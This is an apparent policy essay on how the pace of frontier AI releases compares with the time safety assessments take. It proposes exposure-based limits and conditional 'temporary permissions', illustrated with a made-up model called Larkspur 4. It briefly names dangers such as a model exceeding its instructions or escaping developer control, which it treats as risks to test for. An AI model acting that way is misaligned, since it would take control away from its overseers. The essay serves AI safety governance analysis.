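| GPT-4.5, Feb. 27, 2025 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb. 24, 2025 | – |
| o3, Apr. 16 | 48 | Opus 4, May 22 | 87 |
| GPT-5, Aug. 7 | 113 | Opus 4.1, Aug. 5 | 75 |
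| GPT-5.1, Nov. 12 | 97 | Sonnet 4.5, Sept. 29 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2, Dec. 11 | 29 | Opus 4.5, Nov. 24 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Feb. 5, 2026 | 56 | Opus 4.6, Feb. 5, 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4, Mar. 5 | 28 | Mythos Preview, Apr. 7 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5, Apr. 23 | 49 | Opus 4.7, Apr. 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | 64 | Opus 4.8, May 28 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept. 3 | 69 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9 | 12 |
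| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Sept. 22 | 19 | Opus 5, July 24 | 45 |
| | | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Sept. 1 | 39 |
| | | Opus 5.5, Sept. 22 | 21 |
| | | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Nov. 9 | 48 |

OpenAI's releases were an average of 72 days apart from February to December 2025 and 48 days apart from then until September 22, 2026. Anthropic's were an average of 68 days apart until November 24, 2025 and 39 days apart over the following year.

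Google left more time between its main models. It released Gemini 3 Pro 238 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, on November 18, 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after that, on February 19, 2026. But Google also replaces preview versions between these dates and releases faster "Flash" models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, so its customers see new versions more often than these intervals suggest.

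Such averages depend on which models one counts. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, counts 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. It also reports that Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. The dates in the table don't show that drop. Anthropic's releases averaged 39 days apart from November 2025 to June 9, 2026, and 38 days apart from then to November 9.

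Uneven gaps also affect the share of time that the newest model goes without a complete assessment. If each of Anthropic's assessments had taken 28 days over that year, the newest model would have lacked a complete one 60% of the time. The formula gives 72% because it assumes a release every 39 days. Little's law still holds with uneven gaps, so an average of 0.72 assessments would have been open at a time.

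Testing time has shrunk along with the time between releases, at least at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

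Both accounts could be true. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a shorter period does not have to mean less testing. But *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources also described fewer resources and less thorough work. Running automated tests quickly also doesn't help if they are too easy, which was the problem with the hardest software tasks METR gave Claude Mythos 5 and with Anthropic's influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1. People then need time to build a harder test or find another way to interpret the result.

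Outside reviews have taken from about a month to several months to appear. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report came 35 days after the model's release, and its review of the February Risk Report came after 92 days. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, appeared 159 days after the release of Opus 4, when Anthropic was already selling Sonnet 4.5.

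| Work | Time | Time divided by Anthropic's 39-day interval |
|---|---|---|
| Some tests of OpenAI's models, 2025 | Under 7 days | Under 0.2 |
| Suggested minimum for most tests in the EU Code | 28 days (20 business days) | 0.7 |
| Government access before release under the US order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days | 0.8 |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 35 days from release | 0.9 |
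| Laboratory trial with novices, 2025 | 56 days for the trial alone | 1.4 |
| METR's review of the February section on automated research | 92 days from release of Opus 4.6 | 2.4 |
| METR's review of the Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotage report | 159 days from release of Opus 4 | 4.1 |
| Tests of GPT-4 before release, 2023 | About 6 months | 4.7 |
| Published results of the laboratory trial | 272 days from release of Opus 4 | 7.0 |

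These figures show that automated tests and a few weeks of government testing can fit between two releases, but a trial with human subjects, or an outside review of the developer's whole argument, usually can't unless it starts before release. Not all of the figures are assessment latencies, though. Testing that a developer finishes before anyone uses the model adds nothing to L, and the times measured from release leave out earlier internal use, whose starting date is rarely public.

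### Three possible limits

The simplest limit is that assessment time (L) must be shorter than the time between releases (R), so that a developer completes each assessment before its next release. The developer would never have more than one assessment open, and would get each result while the model was still its newest. But this limit gives the most time to whoever releases least often. Under it, Google could have left Gemini 2.5 Pro without a complete assessment for almost eight months. A developer in a hurry could also meet the limit by running shallower tests.

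A fixed limit, such as 30 days from first use, avoids the first problem. It is the same for everyone, and outsiders can check whether it was met if they know when use began. But the limit stays the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, and whether the missing result concerns flattery or biological weapons.

The third option is to limit exposure, which is roughly the number of users multiplied by the hazard and by the time in days. The hazard is the expected number of serious incidents per user-day (one person using the model for one day) if the model has a problem that the unfinished test would reveal. Once someone has set B, the largest acceptable expected number of incidents, the time limit in days is B divided by the number of users and by the hazard.

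The following invented cases set B at 0.01, or about a 1% chance of a serious incident while the assessment is unfinished.

| Model | Users | Assumed hazard | R | L shorter than R | Fixed limit | Exposure limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist tool | 2 million | 1 incident in 100 billion user-days | 60 days | Under 60 days | 30 days | 500 days |
| Popular, fairly harmless assistant | 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 20 days | Under 20 days | 30 days | 100 days |
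| Popular model that is good at cyberattacks | 100 million | 1 in 20 billion | 60 days | Under 60 days | 30 days | 2 days |
| The same cyber model, restricted | 50,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 60 days | Under 60 days | 30 days | 4,000 days |

The limits differ most for the popular cyber model. Waiting until just before the next release would allow up to 0.3 expected incidents, 30 times the acceptable number, and the fixed limit would allow 0.15. For the harmless assistant, the first limit is stricter than necessary, because 20 days of use would produce only 0.002 expected incidents. A limit of two days means that the developer should either finish the assessment before general release, restrict access, or add safeguards that lower the hazard.

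Exposure is the best of the three in principle because it follows the harm people might suffer. But calculating it requires an estimate of the hazard, which is largely what the assessment is supposed to measure. If the assumed hazard of the cyber model is ten times too low, the limit should be about five hours instead of two days. The developer would also have a commercial reason to choose a low figure, so someone else should set it or at least check it.

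AI companies are not ready to choose B either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they defined the largest risk they would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm, and all scored below 25%. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If B were set that way, one careless release could raise the limit for everyone.

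Counting users also understates the exposure from internal use. A few thousand employees would produce very little exposure by this measure, even with a model like Anthropic's Model 2. Counting the hours the model works with access to sensitive systems would be better here. The 4,000 days allowed for the restricted cyber model is also too long, since a small user group should not let a developer leave an assessment unfinished for a decade.

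A workable rule would sort models into a few broad hazard classes, set a shorter limit on assessment time for more dangerous or more widely used models, and set a fixed maximum for all models. The ratio of assessment time to the time between releases (L/R) would remain useful as a measure of the backlog. If it stays above 1, the developer is starting assessments of new models before finishing the old ones.

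### What happens if progress doubles in speed

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

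The main public evidence on the pace of progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

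METR says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complicated work. Some acceleration seems likely, but a doubling is a best guess.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models to the public releases raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A developer that measured R only between public releases would miss models its staff had already started using.

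Faster progress could mean more frequent releases, larger improvements in each release, or both. Anthropic's average interval between releases has fallen by 43%, from 68 to 39 days, so some of the acceleration may already have made releases more frequent. The table shows what would happen if R halved from eight weeks to four.

| Limit | R = 8 weeks | R = 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| L shorter than R | Under 8 weeks for each assessment | Under 4 weeks |
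| Fixed limit of 30 days, fully used | Newest model lacks a complete assessment 54% of the time; 0.54 open on average | 100% of the time; 1.07 open on average |
| Exposure limit of 0.01 for each model, fully used | 6.5 models and 0.065 expected incidents a year | 13 models and 0.13 expected incidents a year |

If the time between releases halves, a limit set as a share of that time also halves, which would rule out any human trial of the usual length that started at release. A fixed limit stays the same for each model, so it would no longer guarantee that the newest public model is fully assessed before the next one replaces it. An exposure limit has the same weakness if it restarts with every release. The exposure allowance should therefore cover all of a developer's models over a year, so that each model gets half as much time when there are twice as many.

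If the time between releases (R) stays the same but each model improves twice as much over the last, these limits don't change automatically. The exposure limit changes only if someone raises the assumed hazard. The developer would have the same amount of time to examine a larger jump in ability, and its earlier results would be a weaker guide to the new model.

### Ways to close the gap

Developers could speed up their tests, partly by using the same AI that speeds up their research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the study, estimates how much AI must be helping with research. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If only the methods are accelerating, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require both researchers'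 work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power does not grow faster, the amount of work must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra puts the current increase in work at perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

If safety staff got the same tenfold speedup, a 14-week assessment made up of four weeks of computer work and a ten-week trial with people would still take 10.4 weeks. A smaller or shorter trial could finish sooner, but it would be more likely to miss a real danger. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, so faster testing may only lead to an earlier dispute about what the results mean.

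Placing outside evaluators inside the company before release lets their work overlap with the developer's. A 14-week outside review that started eight weeks before release would end only six weeks after it. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks. By Little's law, studying every Anthropic release for that long would require two such teams at a time, or about five people. That is affordable, although METR looked at only one danger and a full assessment covers several.

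The developer may change a model after early reviewers examine it, and they would then have to repeat some of their work on the final version. Early reviewers also depend on the developer for access. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, even in this unusually open study. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which helps its independence, but people who work inside a company for months may still come to share its assumptions.

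A developer can also assess several models together, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, arguing that the same conclusion would apply to later models within a stated scope. Grouping reduces the work but can delay results for individual models. Suppose a developer releases models at weeks 0, 8 and 16, then starts one 14-week assessment of all three. The results arrive 30, 22 and 14 weeks after the models' respective releases. If this pattern repeats, an average of 0.58 assessments are open at a time, compared with 1.75 if each model is assessed separately from its release. However, the average number of released models without a result rises from 1.75 to 2.75. A developer that reports only its open assessments would appear to have improved. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, grouping works best for safeguards that the models share.

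Examining only the differences between versions can bring L down to days for a small update, provided the developer does a full reassessment after a set amount of change. Under this rule, full reassessments come sooner when progress speeds up, which doesn't happen on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's old policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that increase takes about 7.6 months. At twice that speed, it takes 3.8 months, and a report due every six months would have to cover a year's worth of progress at the original rate. But behaviour can change with very little extra compute, as it did when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too flattering. The full reassessment also takes as long as it did before, so the developer has to start it before the total change reaches the trigger.

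Some evidence cannot be collected faster, and releasing models less often is the only one of these measures that allows more time for it. If the assessment is finished 14 weeks after release (L = 14), releasing every 16 weeks instead of every eight would mean that the newest model has a complete assessment 12.5% of the time, up from none. Raising that to half the time would require 28 weeks between releases. Each model might then differ more from the last. Releasing less often to the public also does little to reduce the risks of internal use.

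Competition makes a slower schedule hard to keep. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described an apparent lull on August 19, 2026. There was no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body to test them. Two weeks later, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days of one another, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，"模型疲劳"问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Sam Altman told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up.

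A developer acting alone could give each new model to a small, vetted group and release it to everyone when the assessment was complete. If the time between releases (R) were eight weeks and the assessment time (L) were 14, the public would be two models behind the vetted group for six weeks of every eight and one behind for the other two. The developer would lose sales, but fewer than if it stopped all releases, and every day it cut from L would bring general release a day closer.

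## What a temporary permission for a frontier model should contain

A release to vetted users can serve as a temporary permission, which allows use of a model on stated conditions until its assessment is finished. In 2026, companies, politicians and researchers proposed several ways to decide when a frontier model may go on sale. Few of these proposals deal directly with a model that has passed some of its tests while others are pending.

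### The proposals

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argues for regulating frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release, with protections against political favouritism.

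The essay is ambiguous about whether a model can go on sale before its risk assessment is finished. Amodei wrote that models should stay off the market if they do not meet high safety standards, which suggests that a model with missing tests has to wait. But he also wrote that the government should act when it finds the risks unacceptable based on a third-party assessment. Until that assessment is finished, the government may have no basis for such a finding, and the model would go on sale.

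Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would usually lead to the second outcome. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A missing test can hardly prove that such a disaster is imminent, so a model with an unfinished assessment would nearly always stay on sale.

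Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also criticised the draft for requiring the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model on sale. Hashim further objected that the draft let evaluators certify themselves, which the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would not allow. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

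According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented the framework it had promoted since June. But self-certified evaluators are a much weaker check than the authorised and inspected ones in Amodei's essay. Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, because a private letter from one official had taken Claude Fable 5 offline. Still, a law could give developers a fair hearing and also require them to justify selling a model while important tests are missing.

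In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation to slow it down. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei considered having the government either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or stop companies from training and deploying new models until they have suitable safeguards. Amodei preferred the second option because it rewards companies for developing better safeguards. A federal centre could decide when a pause was needed.

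This would work well when a safeguard is missing, but it is less clear what should happen when the safeguards are ready and a slow test is still running. Anthropic's recent delays were also about safeguards and security. Johnson's article describes a six-week pause in general releases, but the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a six-week pause in pretraining (the main training stage) for the company's next model.

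*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. That is only half the testing time suggested in the EU Code, but it restricts internal use, which most release rules do not cover.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, set out four commitments without dates. In December, the White House published deadlines for creating safety institutions, but not for finishing assessments. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is due to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it should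 have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a model the next day and still keep its promises. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair.

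Academic proposals for approval before release come closer to a conditional permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "release gate", at which a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a potentially dangerous model. If the tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

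Belfield expected only a few companies to train frontier models, each only once or twice a year. Anthropic now releases one every 39 days on average. Some of these models may share a training run, but a regulator would still have many more decisions to make than Belfield expected. A regulator that had to approve each release would need either a large staff or a way to allow releases while slower assessment work continues.

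### Which conditions are worth having

A temporary permission would cover the period after a developer has finished the quick tests and before it has results from the slow ones. A regulator could grant the permission where the law gives it that power. Elsewhere, a developer could publish its own and ask its outside auditor to check the conditions.

**Tests that nobody may defer.** These are tests that take days rather than months and could reveal harm that would be hard to undo, such as automated tests for loss of control and for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The developer should run them on the finished version of the model, at its strongest setting and with its trained refusals removed. It should also compare the model's honesty and respect for limits with those of the last fully assessed version, and check that the misuse filters work on every route to the model.

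A trial with people or a full outside review can finish later, but only if the safeguards would keep the risk acceptable in the meantime even if the result is bad. A fixed list of tests would soon become outdated, as Anthropic found when its influence-campaign test became too easy. The permission should therefore list the questions the tests must answer, and treat a question as unanswered if its test is too easy to be informative.

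The permission should include **a public list of unfinished assessment work**, which takes little effort to produce and lets outsiders notice a missed deadline. Each entry needs a deadline, the version of the model under test and a description of what counts as a finished result. Without that description, a developer could meet the deadline by publishing a weak study. The developer can leave details that would help attackers out of the list.

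**Limits on users, tools or scale** are worthwhile only if they address the risks still being assessed. Other limits inconvenience customers without making anyone safer. If the developer is still testing whether the model helps amateurs make weapons, it can restrict biology questions or check who its users are. If the model might exceed its instructions, checking users does little, and the developer should instead limit the model's access to email, files and other systems.

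The permission should require **closer monitoring and incident reports**, because early use can reveal faults that tests missed. Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. A developer with a temporary permission should have the same time to report a serious incident, including a break-in that injured nobody. Monitoring often detects harm after it has happened, so it cannot replace the minimum tests. Closer monitoring also means examining customers' work, so the developer should relax it once the assessment is complete, unless the results show it is still needed.

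**The permission should name a person who accepts the risk.** Naming someone is useful but weak on its own, because an executive who delays a release may hurt the company's sales. The independent board committees planned under the Accord could also sign, provided their members' pay does not depend on the release.

**The permission must expire unless renewed**, because a developer with a model on sale has little reason to hurry an awkward test. It should be renewable at most once, and only if someone outside the company agrees. Permissions for more dangerous or more widely used models should expire sooner.

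**The permission should include a withdrawal condition fixed in advance.** Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. The same order makes sense here, because a developer that has already seen a bad result will be tempted to argue for a more convenient threshold. The condition may turn out to be wrong, so the developer should be able to challenge it, but the withdrawal should stay in effect during the appeal.

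A permission should also leave the developer's legal liability unchanged. Amodei argued in November that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from claims for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he thinks liability alone cannot make AI safe. People harmed by a model did not agree to its temporary permission and should not lose their claims because of it.

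### An example

The following permission is for Larkspur 4, an imaginary model from an imaginary company called Northgate.

| Condition | Larkspur 4 |
|---|---|
| Period | March 1 to May 30, 2027. The outside auditor may approve one renewal of up to 60 days. |
| Finished before release | Automated tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; a comparison of honesty and unauthorised actions with Larkspur 3; a check of the filters on every access route. |
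| Unfinished work | Long cyberattack tests, due March 22. A trial of novices planning a biological attack, with 40 people using the model and 40 without it, due May 7. An outside review of the whole assessment, due May 21. |
| Limits | Anyone may use the chat service, with broad filters on biology and hacking. Only 500 vetted organisations may let the model act on their computer systems. The weights stay on Northgate's servers. |
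| Monitoring | Northgate checks all sessions in which the model acts on a computer system. It reports serious incidents and unauthorised access to the auditor and the government within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. |
| Who accepts the risk | The chief safety officer, by name, and the board's independent safety committee. Both sign again if the conditions change. |
| Withdrawal: biology | If the trial cannot rule out that the model doubles novices' scores, public access ends within 24 hours. It resumes only when the auditor confirms that stronger filters have withstood expert attacks. |
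| Withdrawal: hacking | If the model takes over the whole test network without help, it loses access to customers' systems within 24 hours. |
| Later versions | Both withdrawal conditions apply to them until Northgate shows that it has fixed the problem. |
| If the permission expires | Customers return to Larkspur 3, whose assessment is complete. Northgate keeps that version running for this purpose. |

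Suppose novices average 25% in the biology trial without the model and 40% with it. The ratio is 1.6, below the limit of two. Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had eight to ten people in each group and a margin of 13 points on each average. With about 40 people in each group, the margin would be roughly half that, or 6.5 points. Treating 6.5 points as a 95% margin on each average gives a plausible range for the ratio of about 1.2 to 2.2. That range includes two, so the trial has not ruled out a doubling, and public access ends.

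With the same averages, Northgate would have needed nearly twice as many participants to bring the top of the range down to two. If it expected a result like this, it would have had a commercial reason to run a larger trial.

If the trial is late, Northgate can ask the auditor to renew the permission until July 29 at the latest. Public access would end then, whether or not the result had arrived.

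### Objections

Temporary permissions may make late assessments seem normal. The EPA's experience with pesticides shows how easily an exception can become routine, and a company might start planning every release around a 90-day permission. But developers already release models with unfinished assessments, often without conditions. A permission can make lateness more costly by restricting what the developer may sell. Northgate should also not get a permission for Larkspur 5 while its assessment of Larkspur 4 is overdue. If it regularly needs temporary permissions, it is probably releasing models too often for its assessments to keep up.

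Deadlines may also encourage shallow tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to use it. A hurried test would probably find less, and a developer could present the result as reassuring. Northgate could not do this in the biology trial, because an inconclusive result counts against it. The same rule is harder to write for cyberattacks, where a failed attack may mean only that the testers gave up too early. The auditor would have to decide how much computing power and expert effort are enough. This gives the auditor a lot of influence, so Bullock's warning about cheap audits applies too. A regulator, or at least someone other than the developer, should choose the auditor.

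Developers will object that delay will lose them customers and help less careful rivals. In his November essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He thought their models were rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies limit how fast they advance AI, unless they would then fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor".

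The concern is reasonable, but nearly every company can name a rival it considers less careful. Such an exception should therefore require the agreement of someone outside the company, and it should never cover the minimum tests. A temporary permission also gives people access sooner than waiting for full approval would. The public would get Larkspur 4's chat service 81 days before the outside review was due, and organisations that defend important computer systems could be among the first 500 to get the more powerful version.

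Regulators may lack the skill to write sensible conditions. Amodei acknowledged in June that regulators often lack the information they need, and that people may not understand a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on subjective risk assessments are vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments. If a permission includes published thresholds, most of the difficult judgment happens at the start, when outside experts can still criticise it. At the deadline, an official mainly has to check whether the result has arrived and what it is. Published thresholds would also have made the order against Fable 5 less arbitrary. But a threshold can still be badly chosen, so officials need some discretion to correct it, and they should publish their reasons when they do.

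Withdrawing a model disrupts the people who rely on it, as happened with Fable 5. Northgate's customers would at least know from the start the expiry date and the conditions for earlier withdrawal, and they could test their products with Larkspur 3 before they needed it. Keeping an old model running costs money, but that is a reasonable expense for releasing its successor early. A hospital or power company that could not safely switch back should wait for the finished assessment. The 24-hour limit could still interrupt some services, and a developer could reasonably give vetted customers more time if the danger came from anonymous users.

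### Open weights

None of these responses works well for open weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. CAISI's finding about the cyberattack abilities of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, came too late to stop attackers from getting the model. If a temporary permission had covered GLM-5.2, withdrawing that permission could have stopped new downloads from official sites and perhaps persuaded large cloud companies to stop running the model, but people with their own copies could have kept using them.

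Expiry and withdrawal are the most important protections in a temporary permission, but they have almost no force once people have downloaded the model's weights. Filters and limits on who can use the model also fail, because people can remove the filters and pass on the files. The developer can monitor use of its own service but not use on other people's computers. That leaves only the minimum tests, the list of unfinished work and the named person, which are worth having but do not make the release temporary.

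The size of the loss depends on how long people keep using the model. If use of the downloaded copies halves every six months and a bad result arrives 90 days after release, about 71% of the model's total use is still to come. A developer that had kept the weights on its own servers could prevent nearly all of that use. Attackers may keep using an old model longer than ordinary users do if newer models have better safeguards.

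A temporary permission therefore makes sense for a hosted model but not for publishing its weights. The developer could offer the model on its own servers under conditions like Northgate's, finish the assessment and then decide whether to publish. This would give outside testers some time with the model while it could still be withdrawn. The final assessment would have to cover what people could do after removing the refusals, retraining the model and connecting it to other tools. It would also need a larger safety margin, because the developer could not fix existing copies of the weights if it discovered a new danger after publishing them.

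This delay would be a real drawback for researchers who need the weights to study how a model works, and for organisations that cannot send private data to another company. For a small model whose abilities are well below any dangerous level, quick tests may be enough to finish the assessment, so it would need no temporary permission. The wait should apply to models near a threshold, where a missing result could change the decision.

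Developers may argue that publishing a model adds little risk when people can already download a similar one. This argument can justify a shorter assessment if the two models remain similar after modification. It does not apply to the first open-weight model to reach a new level of dangerous ability. Developers also should not be allowed to compare their models only with the latest release, because small increases in risk add up.

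An American or European rule would also do little about weights that a company publishes elsewhere. If Chinese models really are 6–12 months behind and their developers keep publishing weights, a dangerous ability could become freely available within about a year of appearing in a restricted American model. Restricting the American model would still give defenders that time to find and fix weaknesses, if they were allowed to use it.
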